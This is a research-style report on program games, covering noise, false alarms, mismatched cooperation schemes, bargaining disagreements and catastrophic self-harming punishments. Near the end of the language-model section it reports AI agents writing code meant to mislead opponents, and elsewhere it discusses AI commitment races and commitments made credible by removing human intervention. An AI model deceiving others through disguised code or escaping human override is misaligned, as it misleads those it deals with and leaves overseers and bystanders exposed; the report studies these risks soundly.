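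The formula for L is limited because it treats m as a fixed rate, as if defecting programs came along at random and the reader missed a certain share of them. But a player who knows how the reader works will choose a defecting program that the reader is likely to miss. A reader that catches 95% of defectors in a test set may catch none of the ones that people actually submit. Cooperative players, however, have no reason to seek out false alarms. So a player who submits a harsh program may still bear the full loss from false alarms while getting much less deterrence than the tests suggested.

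### Noise in repeated games

There is little evidence on how real program games go wrong, but researchers have studied mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for decades. They usually model these mistakes as noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments around 1980 in which people submitted programs to play the repeated game. Tit for tat won both. The economist James Friedman entered the grim strategy of permanent retaliation in the first tournament. Axelrod reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that it scored lowest of all the entries that never defected first. The tournament had no noise, but some entries occasionally defected to test whether the other program would retaliate, and Friedman's entry never cooperated with them again.

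Noise makes permanent retaliation much worse, since it can destroy cooperation even between two copies of the same rule. Suppose each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong. In a match of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, two permanent retaliators cooperate for about 47 rounds on average before the first mistake. After that, the rule calls for both to defect in every remaining round.

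If two players use tit for tat and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, then the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens, which may or may not restore cooperation. In the long run, each cooperates only half the time, however small the error rate. With the payoffs in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, they would average 2 per round instead of 3.

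Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code for the 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit for tat won about 63% of the repetitions. When they added a 1% chance of error to each move, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the rankings changed considerably. Under noise, Otto Borufsen's entry came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. It plays much like tit for tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

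But in their results, rules that cooperated somewhat less than their partners generally did better. The winner under noise cooperated 61% of the time, a little less than the average entry, while tit for tat cooperated 70% of the time. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, because many of the rules' designers would have built in error correction if they had known about the noise.

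*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three remedies, using tournaments, simulations of evolving populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat sometimes lets a defection go unpunished. Contrite tit for tat doesn't retaliate when the partner is only responding to a mistake the player itself made. Pavlov changes its move after a round with a low payoff. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well when the other players haven't adapted to noise. Among players who have adapted, contrition works better because it restores cooperation quickly without leaving the player open to exploitation. They also found that Pavlov was not robust.

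People become more lenient under noise too. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money at Harvard. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another one. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of coming out wrong, and the players knew this. Players learned about their own errors but saw only their partners' actual moves, so they couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate. At this error rate, two people who always try to cooperate have a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a mistake.

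A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. In the other three noisy treatments, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. The table compares these three treatments with similar games without noise, some of which come from earlier experiments.

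| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperating right after cooperation broke down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used a strategy that looked back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

In the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies didn't retaliate against a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. The most common cooperative strategies included punishing once after two defections in a row, and retaliating permanently but only after two or three defections. So people were slower to start punishing than to stop. In every treatment, some people always defected, and no strategy accounted for more than 30% of play, so the players hadn't settled on one way of handling noise.

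Noise didn't always reduce cooperation. When the benefit was 8, people cooperated 78% of the time without noise, 82% at an error rate of 1/16 and 59% at 1/8. Lenient strategies seem to sustain cooperation despite a modest amount of error.

None of these studies let players do anything worse to each other than defect, so they give evidence about when to start and stop punishing, but not about what happens when the punishment is as bad as Wreck.

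### From repeated games to programs

Oesterheld showed how to turn some repeated-game strategies into programs for a game played once. Tit for tat becomes the ε-grounded FairBot. Cooperating without looking corresponds to the first round, before a player has seen the partner move, and simulating the other program corresponds to seeing the partner's last move. The same construction works for any strategy that responds only to the partner's last move.

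The program also inherits properties of the strategy, such as its exploitability, which Oesterheld discussed with Filan. Exploitability is how much more the partner can get than the player who uses the strategy. A player who always defects against tit for tat gains an advantage only in the first round, just as a defector gains one against the ε-grounded FairBot only when the FairBot cooperates without simulating it.

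Generous tit for tat fits this construction because it depends only on the partner's last move. Permanent retaliation doesn't fit, because it depends on the whole history, and neither does waiting for two defections. Pavlov and contrite tit for tat don't fit either, because they depend on the player's own last move, which contrite tit for tat uses to identify the player's mistakes. Cooper and colleagues later designed programs that simulate a full history, so they can copy strategies with longer memories. They prove that, with shared random numbers, a program's expected payoff equals the average payoff per round of the corresponding repeated game.

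The correspondence also shows how reading errors build up. In the chain of simulations between two ε-grounded FairBots, let g be the probability that a program cooperates without looking, and suppose each reading of a simulated cooperation has a 1% chance of showing a defection instead. After one such error, every program further up the chain copies the defection, including the real program at the top. If g is 0.05, the real program wrongly defects in 16% of games.

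The author can reduce this by having the program overlook one simulated defection in five, an idea borrowed from generous tit for tat. An error deep in the chain then usually disappears before it reaches the top. The author can also raise g, which shortens the chain. The next table compares the three designs, each playing against a copy of itself. The last two columns give the average payoff when the program responds to a simulated deviation with defection and when it responds with Wreck at L = 10.

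| Design | False alarms | Missed deviations | Payoff with defection | Payoff with Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.05, copies every defection | 16% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.06 |
| g = 0.05, overlooks one in five | 3% | 24% | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| g = 0.5, copies every defection | 1% | 50% | 2.98 | 2.80 |

All three designs deter a program that always defects, even when the punishment is plain defection. Such a program averages 1.72 against the lenient design and 2.5 against the design with the short chain, both less than it would get by cooperating. The strictest design catches the most defectors but does worst against a copy of itself, and when it punishes with Wreck instead of defection, the players lose almost everything they would otherwise have earned.

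Leniency also loses points against programs that really do defect. A design that cooperates blindly half the time gets 0 instead of 1 in half its games against a defector. The best design therefore depends on how many defectors its author expects it to meet, much as the value of generosity in Wu and Axelrod's study depended on the other players.

Contrite tit for tat does well in repeated games because it recovers quickly from a mistaken punishment. A program game has no later round, so recovery can happen only inside the simulations, before the real move. If an error survives to the top of the chain of simulations, it can't be corrected.

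## When two cooperative programs do not recognise each other

Two cooperative programs can punish each other even when each reads the other's code correctly. Their programmers may both want to cooperate but choose different cooperation schemes. Each program then correctly finds that the other fails its test, and both punish.

### What a mismatch costs

Suppose 95% of the partners a player might meet use the player's own scheme, and the other 5% use an equally cooperative scheme that is incompatible with it. A matching partner brings the player 3. If both programs punish by defecting, a mismatch brings 1, and the player averages

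0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9.

If both punish with Wreck at L = 100, a mismatch brings −97, and the average is

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−97) = −2.0.

More generally, if a share μ of partners is incompatible, the average payoff is 3 − 2μ when programs defect against those partners and 3 − μL when they play Wreck. If all players ignored each other's code and defected, they would get 1 each. Wreck gives a lower average than that once L is above 2/μ, which is 40 when μ is 5%.

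| Incompatible partners (μ) | Defection | Wreck, L = 10 | Wreck, L = 100 | L above which universal defection is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 5% | 2.90 | 2.50 | −2.00 | 40 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 1.00 | −17.00 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.00 | −2.00 | −47.00 | 4 |

The formula for Wreck is the one for false alarms, with μ in place of ε, but a mismatch is harder to fix. A program that raises false alarms at random will usually cooperate with any given partner, while two incompatible programs punish each other every time they meet. Reading the code more carefully doesn't help, because neither program has misread anything. An author who tests a program only against copies of itself, or against programs by colleagues with the same habits, will see no failures.

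A single player can't improve their payoff by changing only their own program. If every partner punishes with Wreck at L = 100, a player who switches to unconditional defection gets −97 against each of them, instead of an average of −2.0. Softening the punishment clause helps only against partners who have softened theirs too, since one player's Wreck imposes the large loss on both. The harsh programs therefore remain an equilibrium, even though everyone would be better off if everyone defected.

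The player can at least choose the most common scheme. If 60% of partners use scheme A and 40% use scheme B, and L is 10, a player averages −1 with A and −3 with B. A harsher threat makes picking the most common scheme more important but doesn't help the player identify it.

### Programs that compare text

CliqueBot is the easiest program to mismatch, because it punishes an opponent whose code differs from its own by one extra space. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that a changed comment has the same effect. A CliqueBot written in C++ will also defect against one written in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

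Suppose two authors write the same rule and have to make ten small choices about spacing, names and branch order. Even if they agree on each choice nine times out of ten, their texts match exactly only 35% of the time. Their programs would then average a payoff of about 1.7 if the punishment is defection and −3.5 if it is Wreck at L = 10.

Authors who can talk beforehand can agree on one text. Oesterheld told Filan that this becomes very difficult when people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and when the programs do more than play a Prisoner's Dilemma. An author could also give CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept. Barasz and colleagues consider this fix brittle, because somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list.

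A looser comparison reduces mismatches but can let defectors through. Filan once entered a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any program that contained a string promising cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, also full of programs that searched for particular words, and thought its winner had contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Programs that prove and programs that simulate

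FairBot avoids these problems because its proofs are about what the other program does. Barasz and colleagues note that it cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) likewise prove results about programs with limited proof searches, and these results hold whatever language the programs are written in.

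That still leaves the question of whether a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that runs simulations. In a 2022 note on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld proved that it can. He considered the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and two other programs:

- CIMCIC, from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation.
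- PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove two things: that the other program will cooperate with it, and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector.

Any two of the four programs cooperate, under one condition on PrudentBot described below, and each pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

The proof is easiest for CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot either cooperates unconditionally or copies CIMCIC's move, so it always cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC can prove this from the code and therefore cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too.

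With the proof-based FairBot, the argument needs Löb's theorem. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if the proof-based FairBot does. This shows that if the ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so both cooperate.

This argument does not depend on the punishment clause, so it still works if either FairBot threatens Wreck. PrudentBot's second check, however, is whether the other program would defect against a defector, and a FairBot that threatens Wreck would play Wreck instead. A PrudentBot that checks literally for Defect therefore refuses to cooperate. The FairBot then finds no proof of cooperation and plays Wreck, although the two would have cooperated if the FairBot had threatened only to defect. PrudentBot's author can prevent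 this by checking for any move other than cooperation, but only if they anticipate the problem.

PrudentBot also needs a condition for cooperating with a partner that randomises. Let g be the probability that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking, so that it defects against a defector with probability 1 − g. Oesterheld's PrudentBot requires this probability to be at least a threshold θ, so the two programs cooperate only if θ is at most 1 − g. The values g = 0.05 and θ = 0.99 each look reasonable separately, but together they make PrudentBot defect, and it averages 1.15 while its partner averages 0.95. If PrudentBot's punishment were Wreck, this pair would get 3 − L in every game.

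### When the proofs run out

Filan worried that programs would have to agree on a proof system, because a program that relies on a very strong one may be hard for others to prove things about. But Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate while using different formal systems, even ones that contradict each other, provided the systems share a suitable core.

Some cooperative programs still fail to recognise each other. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, each of which cooperates only if a strengthened version of Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves that the other program will cooperate. An ordinary FairBot would need to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, and therefore that the strengthened system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so FairBot finds no proof and both punish. Barasz and colleagues say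 that a better-designed test can't solve this in general, because any program of the kind they study fails to cooperate with some WaitFairBot if it defects against defectors.

Practical programs must also stop searching at some point. Two bounded FairBots can cooperate with different search limits, but only if both limits are long enough. If the limit is too short, or the partner's code is too complicated to analyse, FairBot punishes a partner that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues present this as a useful incentive because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. When the punishment is Wreck, however, the incentive can do serious harm to both sides.

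Two programs that give each other the benefit of the doubt can still end up harming each other. Critch and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies defect against each other if their searches are long enough, because Löb's theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling. The same reasoning applies to a program that plays Wreck if it can prove the other won't cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it would play Wreck against each other, even though their text is identical and neither has any reason to defect.

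Program authors can't rely on intuition to spot these mismatches. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two bounded FairBots would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect. Their 2022 paper also leaves several pairings as open problems. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the outcome of every pairing among eight programs, writing some proofs by hand and producing others with an AI agent. Program authors choosing from a fixed library like this could check for mismatches before submitting a program.

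### Different sources of randomness

The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed to simulate whole histories work best when they share a sequence of random numbers. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of randomness, and that two programmers have no set rule for which one to use or how to turn it into a signal to stop simulating.

Oesterheld replied that if the programs differ only in how often they stop, the simulations still end but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. In a later correction, he added that if the programs use different sequences, the players are in the same position as without shared randomness, where the pirates' programs couldn't coordinate their punishments.

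This matters only when the players agree to randomise, because if everyone always cooperates, each simulation shows cooperation whatever numbers it uses. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach they get 3 and 2, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 and 3, and if they choose differently they get nothing. If they let a coin that both can see decide the concert, each player gets 2.5 on average. Two programs that follow different coins end up at different concerts half the time, so each player averages 1.25. If each program also treats a partner that follows a different coin as a deviator, they punish each other every time.

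The rule against reading private random numbers can cause a similar conflict. Filan doubted that players would agree on it, since an author might reasonably regard private numbers as nobody else's business. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that players might want to allow private randomness for choosing a password.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Oesterheld's compatibility result removes mismatches caused by differences in spacing and programming language, and most of those caused by different methods of checking. It doesn't help when the players disagree about what counts as cooperating. This problem is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games, programs like FairBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining problem, which they leave unsolved.

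In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use the Scheduling Game to illustrate the difficulty. Two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to AI assistants, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| What the assistants pick | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
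| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 expects player 2 to submit a flexible program, which picks slot 1 if player 1's program is "always slot 1" and otherwise picks slot 2. This is sensible for player 2 because it picks player 2's favourite slot but still matches a program that always picks slot 1. Player 1's best reply is "always slot 1", which would earn 3 against that program. Player 2 reasons the same way about player 1 and submits "always slot 2". The programs pick different slots, and both players get 0, the worst outcome in the table.

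Neither player has to be very confident to make this mistake. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability c and "always slot 2" otherwise. "Always slot 1" earns 3c on average, while "always slot 2" earns 1 for certain, and no other program earns more than 1. So player 1 should insist on slot 1 whenever c is above one third. Flexibility on both sides would not have helped either, since two flexible programs also pick different slots. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash.

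In the Scheduling Game each player wants a better slot, but players who are sincerely trying to be fair can also disagree. Stastny and colleagues give a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach and 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky. Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, maximising the smaller payoff favours Stravinsky, and maximising the product of the average payoffs favours tossing a coin between them. Two programs that follow different principles can therefore choose different concerts and both get nothing.

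Stastny and colleagues also trained agents to play such games. One of their algorithms learns a cooperative way of playing that maximises a chosen measure of welfare. It also learns a way of punishing, which it uses when the partner stops cooperating. In one game, players collect coins. They achieve the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. Under a measure that values equality, the other player can sometimes take an extra coin, which an agent trained only to maximise the total would treat as defection.

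Agents trained on different measures failed to cooperate. Agents that could switch between several measures cooperated significantly more, but other players can exploit this flexibility. In the lopsided concert game, if player 2's program accepts either concert, player 1 can insist on Bach and leave player 2 with 1 instead of 2. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between cooperating reliably and resisting exploitation will remain. A program can ease this trade-off by refusing unfair offers only some of the time.

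### Two definitions of bullying

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, describes a severe version of this mismatch in *The Commitment Races problem*. Two AI systems each resolve to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two solutions to show that cooperation can fail even when all the payoffs are known.

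Both solutions are standard answers to how two people should divide the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. Suppose two players are dividing $100, get nothing if they disagree, and player 2 has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. Player 1 could gain at most $100 and player 2 at most $50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about $67 and $33.

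If each player follows the principle that favours them, Kalai–Smorodinsky for player 1 and Nash for player 2, they demand $67 and $50, which is more than there is to share. Each demand also exceeds what the other player considers fair, so both punish. They disagree over only about $17, but refusing to deal would cost player 1 at least $50 and player 2 at least $33 compared with accepting the other's terms, and a heavy punishment adds to both losses. If they swapped principles, they would demand only $83 in total and have no reason to fight.

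Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this problem may commit too early, because an agent that commits first can influence others who learn about the commitment before making their own. This pushes agents to decide before they have thought enough about whom they might meet. He compares the result to a game of Chicken in which both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. AI systems could also make such commitments more easily than people, by altering their code.

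Kokotajlo describes these as strong claims that he holds weakly, and he doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome. But the program game reproduces part of his scenario without a race, since both players submit their programs at the same time and neither can revise theirs after reading the other's.

### Programs written by language models

The examples so far come from theory or from specially trained agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that read each other's code. In one experiment, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that check whether an opponent is similar, by methods such as searching its code for keywords, and cooperate if it is. The model wrote the two programs in each pair separately, and the pair then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5%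 of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This is far better than exact matching would have done, but it is weak evidence that the programs recognised each other from their code. The prompt suggested falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, or cooperating in the first round, if the code analysis was inconclusive. Programs that did only this would have cooperated too. The same model also wrote both programs, so they probably resembled each other more than programs by unrelated authors would.

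The programs defected in 58 of their 400 moves, and 57 of those defections came in a first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. A pair that started badly could keep defecting. If the programs had played Wreck each time they defected, they would have wrecked between 29 and 58 of the 200 rounds, depending on how often both defected in the same round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation earned 3 and mutual defection 1. On those assumptions, constant mutual defection would have been better for any L above about 14, and possibly for any L above 7.

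Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well models recognise a cooperative program. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. These figures date from 2025 and don't separate false alarms from missed deviations, but an error rate near 12% would make any large L a poor choice.

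In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 rewrote their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results so far. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the history of play, which does not exist in a program game played only once.

Agents told to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation, while agents told that they could deceive sometimes wrote code meant to mislead. One planned to make a program that predicted its opponent's next move look like a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin. Program writers who worry about such tricks have a reason to make their tests stricter, but stricter tests also make their programs more likely to punish an honest partner.

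## Punishments that are catastrophes, and misjudged payoffs

When two programs punish each other by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players end up where they would have been without any agreement. A punishment clause can't do anything worse, because no move holds a deviator below 1 point. If the agreement fails, each player loses only the 2 points they hoped to gain by cooperating. Punishments in other games can be much harsher, which is easy to miss because the Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example in work on program games.

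Filan suggested to Oesterheld that if a good program fails, it should "fail not so badly". Any program that punishes by defecting meets this standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the game also includes Wreck with L above 2, a program that uses the harshest punishment can leave both players worse off than if they had never tried to cooperate.

### Moves that are worse than no agreement

A player's minimax payoff depends only on that player's own payoffs. The definition of a punishment strategy in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) likewise ignores how the punishment affects the other players' payoffs. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma had an extra move that held a deviator to 0.99 instead of 1 but lowered the punisher's payoff by 1,000. Tennenholtz's general construction would use that move.

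Punishments that also hurt the punisher are common outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Rational Consensus* (2020) studies agents that have to agree on a decision although some may be faulty. An agent that detects a problem decides on a null value, which punishes both itself and whoever caused the problem. The paper shows that, under its protocol, punishing is essentially the agent's best response when the time comes, a test that Wreck fails when L is above 2.

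The Soviet Union built a real threat of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to deter attacks by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. The paper points out that a commitment like this may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines.

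Leaving a human in charge doesn't always help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

A nuclear launch also kills people who had no part in the agreement, and the players' payoffs may not include this harm. Suppose L is 10 and each of 1,000 bystanders also loses 10 if Wreck happens. Each player gains 2 by cooperating instead of defecting, so the agreement is worthwhile for the players as long as the chance of Wreck is below 20%. If the bystanders count too, the total gain is 4 and the total loss from Wreck is 10,020, so the chance has to be below about 1 in 2,500. The players have no incentive to make their programs that reliable, and the bystanders can't submit programs.

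*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that in a network of agents, commitments triggered by a few agents could set off others and do much more damage, a risk that two-player examples leave out.

### Bad agreements that only Wreck can enforce

A harsher punishment also changes which agreements are equilibria. Suppose player 1's program always cooperates, while player 2's program defects against that exact program and plays Wreck against any other. Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so player 2 has no reason to switch programs. If player 1 switches, player 1 gets 3 − L, which is no better than 0 once L is at least 3. The pair is then a program equilibrium, even though player 1 gets nothing for cooperating.

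Plain defection can't enforce this bargain, because player 1 could submit a program that always defects and get 1. More generally, if player 1 always cooperates, player 2 has to cooperate often enough to give player 1 at least the minimax payoff.

| L | Least often player 2 must cooperate | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as bad as mutual defection) | 1/3 of the time | 1 | 3.67 |
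| 2.5 | 1/6 of the time | 0.5 | 3.83 |
| 3 or more | Never | 0 | 4 |

Some of the new equilibria are worse for both players than no agreement. Suppose L is 10 and the agreed programs have player 1 play Wreck half the time and defect otherwise, while player 2 always defects. Each player then averages −3. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would play Wreck every time and both would get −7, so neither switches.

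In this game, Wreck adds nothing good to make up for these. Plain defection can already enforce every outcome that gives both players at least 1, so each outcome that only Wreck can enforce gives at least one player less than mutual defection would. Harsh threats can enforce useful agreements in other settings, such as between programs that detect only one defector in ten. They can also increase the total payoff when one player could help the other a lot at little loss to itself and the other has nothing to offer in return. But the helper then does worse than with no agreement, and the same threat could force it to give help that hurts it more than it benefits the other player.

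The blog post *hell is game theory folk theorems* gives an extreme example. One hundred people each set a dial between 30 and 100, and everyone experiences the average setting as a temperature in Celsius. They all prefer 30, but in equilibrium they all choose 99, because if anyone chooses a different number, everyone else chooses 100 in the next round.

The same thing can happen in a program game with a single round. Each program sets its dial to 99 if all the other programs have the same text as its own, and to 100 otherwise. Someone who submits a program that chooses 30 ends up at 99.3 degrees, slightly worse than 99.

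One reader of the post objected that the result is probably an artefact of the analysis, because nobody in this game gains by hurting anyone else. Another quoted a similar example by the blogger Scott Alexander. In his imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules.

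A reply post, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, argues that the equilibrium at 99 degrees is not robust. One weakness is that a program equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator at a time. If two people choose 30 and the other 98 punish them, the temperature is 98.6, so the two dissenters are better off than at 99. At an agreed temperature of 90, it would take 15 dissenters. The worse the punishment is compared with the agreed outcome, the more people have to rebel together, so harsher punishments protect bad agreements as well as good ones.

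### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

So far the players have known each other's payoffs. Conitzer shows how a small mistake about these payoffs can lead to the worst outcome in a game. In the table, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 7.8, 6 | 9.1, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8.1, 6 | 8.8, 6 | 7, 7 |

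In one Nash equilibrium of this game, player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Left or Centre with equal probability. Player 1 averages 8.5 and would average 8.45 by switching to Middle or Bottom, while player 2 gets 9. In another equilibrium, player 1 chooses Bottom, player 2 chooses Right, and each gets 7. The first equilibrium looks like the natural choice.

Now suppose that player 1's payoffs from Middle and Bottom are 0.1 higher when player 2 chooses Left or Centre. Tossing a coin between Middle and Bottom then gives player 1 a higher expected payoff than Top whatever player 2 does, so player 1 should never choose Top. Player 2 then does best with Right, and player 1's best reply to Right is Bottom, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one that gives each player 7.

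If player 1 believes the first version and player 2 believes the second, they may choose Top and Right and get 0 each. Player 2's own payoffs are the same in both versions, so looking at them would not reveal the mistake.

This example involves no punishment, but Conitzer argues that such mistakes matter even more when threats hold an agreement together, because they can set off punishments that were "never meant to actually be played". He proposes looking for agreements that require knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes, not how much more they like one than another. For example, we can safely assume that a student prefers an A to a B and a B to a C, but a student who needs a B to stay in the programme will take very different risks from one who needs straight As.

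Conitzer's robust equilibrium has two parts. The first, p, gives the probability of each combination of moves when everyone complies. The second, q, gives the moves that the others use to punish each possible deviator. The pair is a robust equilibrium if, for every player, every alternative move and every set of payoffs consistent with that player's ranking,

average payoff under p ≥ average payoff from the alternative move against q.

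He defines it for games in which players can let a neutral mediator choose their moves, and the mediator punishes anyone who doesn't. He suggests the results may carry over to program games, because other researchers have conjectured that the two settings allow the same outcomes.

Both versions of the game in the table have the same robust equilibrium, in which the players choose Top and Centre and get 9 each. If player 1 deviates, player 2 chooses Right. If player 2 deviates, player 1 chooses Bottom. A punished player gets at most 7, which both players rank below 9 in either version, so the disagreement over 0.1 no longer matters.

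This protects against misjudged payoffs but not against false alarms. If player 2's program wrongly punishes player 1, who is still choosing Top, they end up at Top and Right with 0 each. A mistaken punishment by player 1 does less harm, since choosing Bottom against Centre gives 8.8 and 6.

A robust equilibrium can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without Wreck. Players rank mutual cooperation above both mutual defection and being exploited, so the threat of defection is enough regardless of how strong those preferences are.

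Unequal bargains, by contrast, can break when a player's payoffs are misjudged, even if the ranking of outcomes is right. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time, so the first player averages 1.8. If the first player actually values mutual defection at 2.9 instead of 1, their ranking stays the same, but they would rather defect and be punished. If the punishment is Wreck and both players rank it last, no misjudgement that leaves their rankings unchanged can break the bargain.

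This is an advantage of harsh threats, but it applies to any bargain, including the one in which player 1 gets nothing. Conitzer proves that some games, including a version of matching pennies, have no robust equilibrium. Adding a Wreck that everyone ranks last would make every outcome of such a game a robust equilibrium. The guarantee also fails if the ranking is wrong, as it is when someone offers a bribe like the earlier one of 1,500 for defecting.

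### Doubts about whether the partner will cooperate

Players may also know each other's usual payoffs but suspect that something is different this time. *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2009) studies this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets b, and the cooperator gets −c.

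If both players are certain of these payoffs, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation as long as

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1,

where δ can again be the chance of another round. The loss c plays no part, because nobody expects to be exploited. Chassang and Takahashi then add a small doubt. Each round has a number between 1 and N, drawn at random, and in round number N player 1 has an overwhelming temptation to defect. Player 1 knows the number. Player 2 sees either the correct number or one less, with equal probability. When N is large, the temptation almost never occurs.

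If player 2 sees N − 1, the true number is equally likely to be N − 1 or N, so there is at least a 50% chance that player 1 will defect. Suppose that is enough to make player 2 defect too. Then if player 1 sees N − 1, player 1 knows that player 2 sees either N − 1 or N − 2 and has at least a 50% chance of defecting, so player 1 also defects. Player 2 then defects on seeing N − 2, and so on down to 1. A temptation to defect in one round out of a million can therefore end cooperation in all of them.

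Cooperation survives only if a player is willing to cooperate when the partner is as likely to defect as not. Under permanent retaliation, cooperating then earns 1/(1 − δ) or −c, and defecting earns b or 0. The condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c.

Rescaling the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. With the doubt included, δ has to be above 1/2, up from at least 1/3 in the earlier calculation.

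Chassang and Takahashi call b − 1 the predatory incentive, which is to exploit a partner who cooperates, and c the preemptive incentive, which is to defect because the partner might. Permanent retaliation reduces the predatory incentive but strengthens the preemptive one, because a player who cooperates while the partner defects loses c and then suffers the same permanent punishment as the defector.

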